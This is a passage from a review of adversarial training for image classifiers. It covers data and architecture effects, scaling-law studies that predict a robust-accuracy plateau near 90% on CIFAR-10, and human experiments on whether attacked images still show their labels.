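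| Adversarial weight perturbation | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 53.08 to 56.17 | 3.09 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | WideResNet-28-10, extra real images | 59.53 to 60.04 | 0.51 |
| New version of the TRADES-style loss | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.31 to 67.73 | 0.42 |
| Peng and colleagues' network design | size 70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 70.69 to 71.07 | 0.38 |

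A larger network helps about twice as much when there are additional training images. Uesato and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2019. With their largest training sets, the network underfit, and robust accuracy was low even on the training images. Increasing the depth from 34 to 106 layers with the same 200,000 web images raised robust accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3%.

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training, for example 99.9% of the old average plus 0.1% of the newest weights, and uses the averaged network for testing. This smooths out the jumps between updates. Cutout and similar alterations to the training images had failed to beat early stopping, but *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) reports a significant gain in robustness from combining them with weight averaging.

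Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, perturbs the weights as well as the image. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This favours networks whose loss stays low when their weights change a little. The method raised robust accuracy by about 3 points with CIFAR-10 alone, but by only 0.5 with 500,000 extra photographs. This difference is consistent with a method that mainly counteracts overfitting, since the extra photographs already prevent much of it.

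The effect of smooth activation functions is harder to isolate. An activation function transforms each number inside the network, and the gradient of the common one, ReLU, jumps at zero. Smooth functions avoid this jump, which should make the gradients used in adversarial training more informative. One WideResNet-28-10 with a smooth, adjustable function reached 61.55% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% for Rebuffi and colleagues' network of that size. But it also trained on about 6 million synthetic images, while their network used only 1 million.

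Vision transformers show how much the assessment of an architecture can depend on how it is trained. In 2022 the best robust transformer on the leaderboard reached 57.58% with extra data, far below WideResNets of the time. Wu and colleagues' transformer later beat every WideResNet, but only after its full 10,000 epochs of training. At 2,000 epochs it was 1.5 points above the WideResNet that Wang and colleagues had trained on the same 50 million synthetic images. The architecture may explain some of that lead, but the two teams' training procedures were not identical.

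Other changes mostly save time. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with ordinary training and switches to adversarial training later. It reports similar or better robustness with 8 to 25% less training compute.

### Leaving out the hard images

Removing the hardest training images can improve robust accuracy, an exception to the pattern that more images help. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. After 100 epochs on the full set, they either continued with all the images or dropped the hardest ones. Dropping them improved accuracy on new images, and the gain was larger for robust accuracy under adversarial training than for clean accuracy under ordinary training.

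Their theory uses a two-class classifier with a straight boundary. How strongly an image pulls on the weights depends mainly on 1 − σ(d), where d is the image's distance from the boundary on the correct side and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. An easy image at d = 5 has a pull of 0.007, and a hard one at d = 1 has a pull of 0.269. If an attacker moves both images 0.8 towards the boundary, the pulls become 0.015 and 0.450. The difference between them grows from 0.26 to 0.44, almost entirely because the hard image's pull increases. A larger attack budget widens the difference further.

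Experiments with real networks give the same result. Lee and colleagues compared the 10,000 hardest training images with the 10,000 easiest. As they raised the perturbation budget used in training from 0 to 8/255, the network's errors on the hard images grew much more than on the easy ones. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100, accuracy on the attacked hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easy images hardly changed. They conclude that the network was memorising the hard images and that this causes robust overfitting.

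The timing alone does not prove this, because the lower learning rate could have caused both changes. The pruning experiment is stronger evidence, since removing the hard images improved the result. But researchers cannot reliably tell in advance how many images to remove. Lee and colleagues therefore propose keeping all of them and training the model to be less certain about the hard ones. For an easy cat picture the training target might be close to 100% "cat", and for a hard one perhaps 80%, with the rest spread over the other classes. They report better robustness across several datasets and training algorithms.

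The hard-image result is compatible with the gains from extra data. Carmon and colleagues had kept the web photographs that were easiest for a classifier to label, and the additional SVHN images are also easier than the core set. A large supply of fairly typical images helped in those experiments, which give no evidence that hard or ambiguous images would have worked as well. The top RobustBench entry without added images, at 58.09%, comes from a 2024 paper on filtering the training data. A network of the same size from 2020, with neither filtering nor added images, scored 56.82%, so filtering gains about one point, far less than extra images do.

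### From 58.09% to 73.71%

The best entry trained with synthetic images scores 15.6 points higher in robust accuracy than the best one trained without them. It also uses a much deeper network, a WideResNet-94-16 instead of a 34-20, and its training time may differ. Nobody has entered the same design without synthetic images, so we can't tell from these entries how much of the gap comes from the images.

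Comparing networks of the same size gives a better estimate. The robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 networks rose 9 points, from 57.14% without added images to 66.10% with 100 million generated ones. Wang and colleagues' better generator, together with any other changes they made, added another 4.6 points. The last 3 points, to 73.71%, came with both a larger network and 300 million images. With 100 million generated images, even Gowal and colleagues' small ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, slightly above every network of any size trained only on CIFAR-10.

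Nobody can neatly divide the gain in robust accuracy among data, network size and computation, because each makes the others more useful. With only 50,000 images, a long training run leads to overfitting and a larger network adds little, but both are worth the extra computation when there are many more images.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone therefore stalled below 60% largely because there were too few images and because training choices made the shortage worse. These experiments do not explain why the leading model still gets 26% of the test images wrong under attack. It learned from 6,000 times as many synthetic images as CIFAR-10 has real training images, so memorising a small training set is unlikely to be the reason. Imperfect generated images or too small a network could still cause some of these errors.

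## Scaling studies: how far more compute and data would go

Better generated images and larger networks both mainly require more computation. If nothing else limits robust accuracy, it should keep rising as compute budgets grow. To estimate how fast, researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They can then use the formula to predict robust accuracy at budgets that nobody has tried.

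### Eight network sizes and seven grades of image

The most detailed scaling study of adversarial training also produced the 73.71% network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They otherwise followed the 2023 recipe of Wang and colleagues, which uses TRADES with β = 5, a ten-step PGD attack and weight averaging. Each network rarely saw the same image twice, so longer runs used more new images, which largely keeps robust overfitting from affecting the results.

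They also varied the quality of the images. A diffusion model that takes fewer steps makes worse pictures. One diffusion model run for 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps, plus two other generators, gave them seven grades of image. They graded the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. An existing image-recognition network converts every image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features for real (r) and generated (g) images:

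$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better, and 0 means that the means and covariances match exactly. The seven grades ranged from 35.54, for five steps, to 1.65.

For the fits, Bartoldson and colleagues tested each network with a 40-step PGD attack, which needs much less computation than AutoAttack. It also gives accuracies about one point higher, so the predictions below are too high by that much for direct comparison with the leaderboard.

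### A formula with three terms

Their main formula has the same shape as a well-known scaling law for language models:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

L is the TRADES loss on the test images, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the limited size of the network, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of images. They shrink towards zero as N and D grow, respectively. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images of the same quality. The exponent β is unrelated to the weight β in TRADES.

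The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The two constants with primes depend on image quality:

$$E'=0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},\qquad B'=9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}$$

Poorer images therefore raise the floor and also reduce the part of the loss that more images can remove.

For the largest of the eight networks, trained on 100 million of the best images, the three terms are

$$L\approx 0.061+0.109+0.561=0.731$$

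The floor makes up more than three quarters of this loss. The rest shrinks slowly. Halving the first term would take about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second would take about 20 times as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies using a straight line fitted to their trained networks, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.731 corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 71%.

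### The cost of a training run

Computation is measured in FLOPs, single additions or multiplications. For these networks the total is close to

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 7822\,N\,D$$

With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, that is 7822 × 316,000,000 × 100,000,000, or about 2.5 × 10²⁰.

The usual estimate of training compute for language models is 6ND, where D counts tokens instead of images. The factor is much larger here partly because a WideResNet applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so a forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter. Adversarial training increases the factor further, because each training step takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary step. Building the attacked image accounts for 21 of the 27, one for the clean image and two for each of the ten PGD steps. The TRADES loss and the weight update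 account for the other 6.

Adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training. This is slightly less than the elevenfold estimate from counting forward and backward passes, because the attack computes gradients only for the image, not for the weights.

The loss formula and the rule for how much compute training takes together determine the best way to divide a given amount of compute between network size and number of images. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a network about three times as large and about three times as many images. Extra images help less when they are the worst ones, made in five steps, so the same increase should then go into a network about five times as large and only about twice as many images.

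### More robustness from the same budget

By this calculation, the network with which Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same compute on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained it on more images, and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. This is good evidence for the scaling laws within the range of existing budgets, since a network sized according to them outperformed the earlier one.

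The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image. An even smaller network, half the recommended size, can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training compute. It has to see a little over twice as many images, but each image takes about half the computation.

Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training on 300 million synthetic images and no real ones. The network that set the 73.71% record had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million synthetic examples, some of them repeats, with one real CIFAR-10 image added for every seven synthetic ones. The compute rule gives an estimate of about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs for that run.

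From there, with images of the same quality, the formula predicts that the next tenfold increase in compute would add about 2.4 points and the one after that about 1.8. Each further tenfold increase would add about a quarter less than the one before.

### The predicted plateau

With perfect images (FID = 0) and unlimited parameters and data, only the floor of 0.48 remains. The straight line converts this to 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict. Human performance was about the same in their own small test, and they estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 700 million times the compute of their record run, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 roughly 3,000 years. Under their formula, the network would have a few trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of 32-pixel-wide images in ten classes.

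The 10³⁰ figure is only a rough order of magnitude. Estimated human performance was 90.46%, slightly above the 89.8% at which the curve levels off, so according to the formula no amount of compute would quite reach it.

Better images account for a large part of the predicted gain. With the best generator the study had (FID 1.65), the floor is 0.561 and the plateau is only about 84%. The last 6 points would have to come from better generators, because neither a larger network nor more of the same images could provide them.

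### Is the floor real?

The plateau depends heavily on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two others besides the main one. The "envelope" fit draws a power law through the lowest loss at each level of compute. It has no floor, so the predicted loss keeps falling as compute grows. The "bottleneck" fit has a floor and a more complicated data term, in which poor image quality limits how much more images can help.

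The table compares their predicted losses at 10²⁵ FLOPs for images with an FID of 1.76, and their minimum losses for perfect images. The same linear function converts each loss to an accuracy.

| Fit | Loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs | Accuracy (%) | Floor with perfect images | Accuracy at the floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 88 | none | none |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 80 | 0.48 | 90 |
| Bottleneck | 0.63 | 79 | 0.52 | 87 |

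The envelope fit predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, but the main formula rules out that loss at any budget because its floor for the same images is 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues consider these results similar, despite this conflict over how low the loss can go. We can't tell from existing networks which prediction is right, because 10²⁵ FLOPs is about 7,000 times the compute of the record run.

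The loss must have a floor above zero, because approaching zero would require near-certainty about the label of every attacked image, including any that are truly ambiguous. But its height is hard to estimate from networks whose losses are still far above it. Bartoldson and colleagues left out small networks trained on large sets of good images because these underfit. Including them moves the estimated floor from 0.48 to 0.49. This small change is reassuring about the curve's constants, but it doesn't test whether the curve has the right shape.

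The bottleneck fit gives less independent support than it seems to. The search for its constants started from floors of 0.5 and 0.6 and ended at 0.52. Several other constants ended at one of their starting values, to the precision given, which suggests the data determined them only loosely.

The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. The straight line fits the trained networks very well, but none of them got much above 70% accuracy. The line can't hold down to a loss of zero, where it would give an accuracy of 126%. If the relationship stops being linear before the loss falls to 0.48, the plateau is not at 90%.

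The assumption of perfect images, with an FID of zero, is also an extrapolation, because the best grade of image had an FID of 1.65. The main formula correctly predicted results for two grades that its constants had not been fitted to, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76, but it fitted poorly when the worst grade was included. Even an FID of zero would not guarantee that generated images are as useful as real ones, because FID compares only means and covariances.

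The bottleneck fit implies a limit of about 79% with images of the quality now available, even with unlimited compute. This prediction may soon be testable, since the record WideResNet is probably at about 75% on the same scale. A WideResNet that clearly exceeded 79% with such images would refute that fit, though not the main formula.

### More compute without much more data

An earlier study came to a gloomier conclusion. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They varied the network size, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some of the networks a million synthetic images. They sorted the runs into 19 bands by compute, took the best AutoAttack score in each, and fitted

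$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A network at 60% would gain 1.4 points.

This formula has no ceiling and would eventually pass 100%, so it can't be used to find where robustness stops. Its exponent is also rounded too coarsely for long extrapolations. With an exponent of 0.01, going from 60% to 90% would take 1.5¹⁰⁰ times the compute, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. But the unrounded exponent could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, and over that range the required increase in compute varies from about 10¹² to 10³⁵ times.

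The slow growth partly results from the study's design. No network was trained on more than a million synthetic images, so extra compute mostly went into larger networks, stronger attacks and more passes through the same data. Debenedetti and colleagues found much better scaling with synthetic images than without them. Bartoldson and colleagues increased the data along with the network and gained more robustness per unit of compute.

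Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing earlier work. One of their runs copied a setup for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%, but it reached only 59.92%, even after careful checks of the code and settings. Their best network reached 60.14%. The 3.7-point gap between the two teams' results for the same setup is more than twice the gain their formula predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. The exponent is only a rough guide, because results differ this much between teams and there were no repeated runs to measure chance variation.

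### Transformers

All the CIFAR-10 fits so far describe WideResNets. The best evidence that another architecture can follow a different scaling curve is Wu and colleagues' transformer, which outscored the record WideResNet. If an epoch means the usual 50,000 images, both networks trained on 500 million examples, counting repeats, though the transformer had far fewer distinct images.

Training the smaller transformer for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. Switching to the larger transformer gave a slightly smaller gain.

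Wu and colleagues also trained the same network with and without synthetic images, a comparison the leaderboard lacks. After 1,000 epochs, the smaller transformer reached 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on CIFAR-10, and 73.6% when trained only on synthetic images. The true benefit is probably smaller than this gap of almost 17 points, because they did not use early stopping, which matters most for small training sets. The result still suggests that synthetic images account for much of the rise on the leaderboard.

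A few networks are not enough to tell whether transformers have a lower floor or approach the same floor faster. Bartoldson and colleagues suggested testing transformers on ImageNet next, but comparable fits for transformers or for ImageNet are still scarce. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that more training images reduced both clean and robust error for a standard transformer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, but it does not fit a curve that could be extended to larger budgets.

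### A billion photographs

The largest experiment on ImageNet shows no sign of a plateau yet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on up to 1.3 billion photographs from the web. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who set the CIFAR-10 record in 2023.

They kept the compute manageable by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage uses small versions of the images and a weak attack of one or two steps. The short second stage uses full-sized images and a three-step attack. For their smallest transformer, adding the second stage raised accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack from 39.3% to 52.5%. They estimate that using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute for their largest network.

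Web photographs have captions instead of class labels, so the team used an existing language network to convert each caption into a list of numbers, and trained the image network to produce a matching list for the attacked photograph.

The table shows how accuracy changed with the network and the data. Compute is relative to the first row, and robust accuracy is accuracy under the twenty-step attack at a budget of 4/255.

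| Transformer | Training images | Compute | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| Large | 1.3 million | 3.4 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| Huge | 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| Large | 13 million | 3.4 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| Large, longer training | 13 million | 6.8 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| Huge, longer training | 13 million | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| Large, longer training | 400 million | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
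| Huge, longer training | 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On the smallest dataset, going from the large to the huge transformer added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With 13 million images and longer training, the same change added 2.2 points. More varied images also helped without extra compute, with the large transformer gaining 1.4 points from the 13-million-image set.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained an even larger network, with a billion parameters, which reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% clean accuracy. It used about 12 times as much compute as the previous best model in their comparison, which reached 59.6% and 78.9%. Its robust accuracy is also more than 11 points above that of the leader on RobustBench's ImageNet list, so progress on ImageNet continued after 2023, although the list suggests it stopped. The researchers ran AutoAttack themselves, on the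 5,000 images that RobustBench uses.

From the first row of the table to the last, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, far more than the 2.4 points predicted for the next such increase on CIFAR-10. One reason is that clean accuracy on ImageNet still had room to rise. Clean accuracy rose by 10.3 points and robust accuracy by 15.7, so about a third of the robust gain came from a smaller gap between the two. The perturbation budget is also half as large as on CIFAR-10, and the added images were real photographs, whereas the synthetic CIFAR-10 images come from a generator with its own limits.

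These results count against treating the 90% plateau as a general limit on adversarial training, though they do not refute the plateau itself, which applies to another dataset and a larger perturbation budget. Wang, Li and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, and the trend could flatten above 71%, as it seems to on CIFAR-10.

### Scale without adversarial training

Ordinary training on very large datasets also makes networks more resistant to some changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change, and fitted

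$$\text{attack success rate (\%)}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

Each tenfold increase in data goes with a fall of about 3 points, from 36% at the small end of the range to 23% at the large end. A tenfold increase in model size goes with a fall of about 13 points. Models trained on more data also tend to be larger, so the first formula probably attributes some of the effect of size to data.

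The kind of data mattered too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute much of DINOv2's robustness to its carefully selected training images.

But their attacks covered images with geometric patterns, pasted in objects, added noise or blur, or used artistic versions of the same subjects. None searched for the worst-case change, the one that would fool a particular model. A network can do well on all of these attacks and still fail completely under PGD, and Carmon and colleagues had found that extra photographs alone do not prevent this. The falling attack success rates are therefore not evidence that scale alone will raise the ceiling on robust accuracy as the leaderboard measures it.

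### Language-model classifiers

Researchers have also measured how attack and defence scale for language models that classify text. An attacker typically searches for text that misleads the model, and succeeds more often with more compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examines what happens when attacker and defender both use more compute. As Zimmerli and colleagues summarise this line of research, larger size alone does not consistently make models more robust, and for a model of fixed size, additional attack compute currently gains more than additional adversarial training. Larger models benefit more from adversarial training, which may eventually favour the defender. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that the compute needed to push attack success below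 10% grows as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much defensive training. This result comes from a single preprint on one model family, and because it concerns a fixed target of 10%, it does not estimate the highest robustness that training could reach.

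## Experiments with people: whether the attacked images still show their label

AutoAttack counts an answer as wrong whenever it differs from the photograph's original label. That is fair only if the attacked picture still shows the labeled object. If a change of at most 8/255 makes a horse look like a dog to most people, a network that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though it agrees with them. Such pictures are called invalid adversarial images. They would put a ceiling on benchmark scores, however good the training.

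### Three people and 2,629 images

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images among the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of all these images on a web page, at their own pace over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or higher. They then did the same for the original photographs. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked set as a fourth rater.

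The average person was right on about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 on 44%. People were on average 25% less accurate than on the original photographs, and each person was at least 21% less accurate. So an attack aimed only at a network also made the images much harder for people.

Because one rater can make a mistake or guess correctly by luck, Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four raters got it right, or if one got it right with higher confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. These images seemed to show an object of the wrong class. In the few published examples, the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

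The rule can err in both directions. Four raters guessing blindly among ten classes would give two or more correct answers on about 5% of images, so a few unrecognisable pictures may have passed as valid. But the network had misclassified 632 of the 2,629 photographs even without an attack, and people also made mistakes on the originals, so some of the 727 may have been unrecognisable from the start. The count is rough because it relies on only three people, all from the group that ran the study. The team has put some of the images online as a quiz so others can check it.

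*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers a little outside support. It describes showing an audience two images attacked with the usual budget of 8/255. Most people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had. But this was an informal demonstration with two chosen images and a short list of possible answers.

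### Where the figure of 90.46% comes from

The raters saw only the images that the network got wrong. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right. The average person had labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 correctly, so

$$\frac{7371+1675}{10000}\approx 90.46\%$$

Nobody tested people on the 7,371 images, and the estimate assumes they would label all of them correctly. It would fall by 0.7 points for every 1% of these images that people mislabeled, so it is an upper limit on how well these people would have done.

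The attack was also aimed at the network. An attack on a person's own visual system, if anyone could compute one, would probably find different and more damaging changes, so the 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy in the leaderboard's sense. Similarly, GPT-4 would score 85.31% with the same credit for the 7,371 images, far above the record network, but only because nobody had attacked GPT-4. The close match between the human estimate and the plateau near 90% in the scaling study is therefore weaker support for that plateau than it first appears.

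Bartoldson and colleagues then removed the 727 invalid images and calculated both scores again on the remaining 9,273.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network (%) | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| Estimated human accuracy (%) | 90.46 | 96.46 |
| Gap (points) | 16.8 | 17.0 |

Both scores rise by about 6 points, and the gap between them stays at about 17 points. The human score on valid images is somewhat inflated, because images were removed based on the same people's answers.

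Invalid images account for 727 of the network's 2,629 errors, or 28%. At least one rater could still identify the right class in each of the other 72%, and the average person labelled about 83% of those images correctly. A classifier that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.73%. Invalid images are therefore a good reason not to expect 100%, and they may help explain why a scaling curve would level off below it. But the best network on the leaderboard scores 74%, and invalid images account for only about 7 of the 26 points it loses, so the other 19 must have a different cause.

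Even the 92.73% is not a strict mathematical limit, because a picture that no longer looks like a horse to anyone might still contain traces of the horse that a network could use. A score is impossible only when an attacker can turn photographs from different classes into the same picture, as with the grey squares at very large budgets. Human answers can't show whether that happens at 8/255.

Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker ten-step attack used in training to a photograph of a horse, and the result could pass for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training on such an image would teach the network to call a dog-like picture a horse. They suggest removing these images from training too, but they have only preliminary examples and have not measured how much this would help.

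### Attacks that people barely notice

Earlier laboratory work had found much smaller effects on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built their attacks using ten ordinary ImageNet networks together. They gave each network an initial layer that blurred the image away from the centre, roughly as the eye does. The budget was 32/255, four times the usual one on CIFAR-10 and large enough for people to see the change.

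The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its strength and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. Most participants did worse with the real attack than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

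Another test gave people only wrong answers to choose from. They might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people chose the attack's target more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to recognise.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the first effect. The team overlaps with the 2018 one, and its first experiment has the same design and group sizes, so it apparently uses the same data. The attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval) over the flipped control. In a separate test on cats and dogs, about 50 people with unlimited time made errors on 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of control images. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that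 a perturbation this large may simply cover up useful parts of the picture.

They therefore ran three more experiments with smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, no time limit and about 390 people in each. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, an attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. In some blocks of trials the task was to pick the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. On average, participants picked the copy that the attack had pushed towards the named class 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

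At the smallest budget, 2/255, people gave the answer the attack was designed to produce in 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the attack gave it in 85.3%. The attack's effect on people's preferences was reliable but tiny. People made few mistakes, even at 16/255, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name what a single attacked image showed, so the attacked images still showed their labels.

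Comparing two copies of one photograph also addresses an older dispute. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* had reported that people can guess which label a machine will give to an attacked image, for images ranging from television-like static to handwritten digits. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* objected that participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of answers. In its own experiments, agreement between people and the machine fell to near chance once the design controlled for this. In the cat-and-truck experiment, participants chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, and a general preference for one picture can't explain that difference.

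Veerabadran and colleagues obtained the bias with both a convolutional network and a transformer, two very different designs. They argue that people and networks both respond to subtle regularities in natural images. If they are right, at least some of the apparent noise in adversarial perturbations is information about the target class, though people give it very little weight.

### Attacks on robust networks change what people see

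Attacks affect people much more when they target a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared attacks on four versions of an ImageNet ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Raters recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

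With an attack budget of 30, changes computed from the network trained with a budget of 3 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. Equally large changes computed from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Both attacks started from the same photographs, so the difference came from how the networks had been trained. Showing the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds hardly weakened the effect.

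Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a chosen category. At the same budget, people named the attack's target in 60% of their answers, compared with 11% expected by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target, within the same budget, didn't steer them at all. People were still harder to fool than a second robust network of the same type, and the change needed was about twice as large.

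A likely reason is that an ordinary network responds to patterns that people ignore, so an attack can fool it without changing anything people rely on. Adversarial training stops the network from responding to many of those patterns, so the attack then has to alter edges, textures and shapes that people also use.

This makes the invalid images on CIFAR-10 less surprising, but it also means their number depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues counted them for only one network. Attacks on a network that relied on the same features people use might produce more than 727 invalid images, which would put the practical ceiling below 92.73%.

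The 90% disruption rate doesn't carry over to the ImageNet leaderboard, because the budget is much larger. Gaziv and colleagues used images with 150,528 numbers each. On a 0 to 1 scale, the largest l2 change that the leaderboard's limit of 4/255 allows is

$$\tfrac{4}{255}\times\sqrt{150528}\approx 6.1$$

Their budget of 30 is about five times that. Nobody has yet made a count like the one on CIFAR-10 for ImageNet at 4/255.

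A change can also be very visible and leave the label intact. Zimmerli and colleagues covered photographs with geometric patterns that had fooled many of their models, then asked six people to classify them, with ten classes to choose from and no time limit. Accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level, so networks' failures on those pictures can't be explained by the images no longer showing their labels.

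### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

If attacks on robust networks work on people, robust networks might have learned something close to human categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this directly on four robust ImageNet networks. They used an image generator and searched for pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. For a picture x, with network 1 assigned class A and network 2 assigned class B, the search minimised

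$$-\log p_1(A\mid x)-\log p_2(B\mid x)$$

where p is the probability that a network gives to its assigned class. If both probabilities are 0.9, the sum is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is 2.31. The search therefore favours pictures that one network confidently calls, say, a lion and the other a race car.

Sixty people judged the resulting 1,008 pictures with no time limit, ten people to each picture, choosing between the two classes in dispute. Each network's label matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made to target that network. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks' labels matched their choice only about 50% of the time.

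The design guarantees part of this result. Whichever class a person picks, one of the two networks is right and the other wrong, so the average over the four networks has to be about 50%. The result is still informative because no network did better than the others. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues showed that a network with human-like judgments would have reached about 86%.

The test of 17 other robust networks from RobustBench avoids this problem because none of them was used to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

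These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated pictures lie outside that range. Near a photograph, a network can be sensitive to some of the same changes as people are, while farther away its class boundaries differ from theirs. All 21 networks in the study were robust, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to people than ordinary training would have. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that made this comparison. When a robust network and an ordinary one gave different answers, people tended to agree with the robust one.

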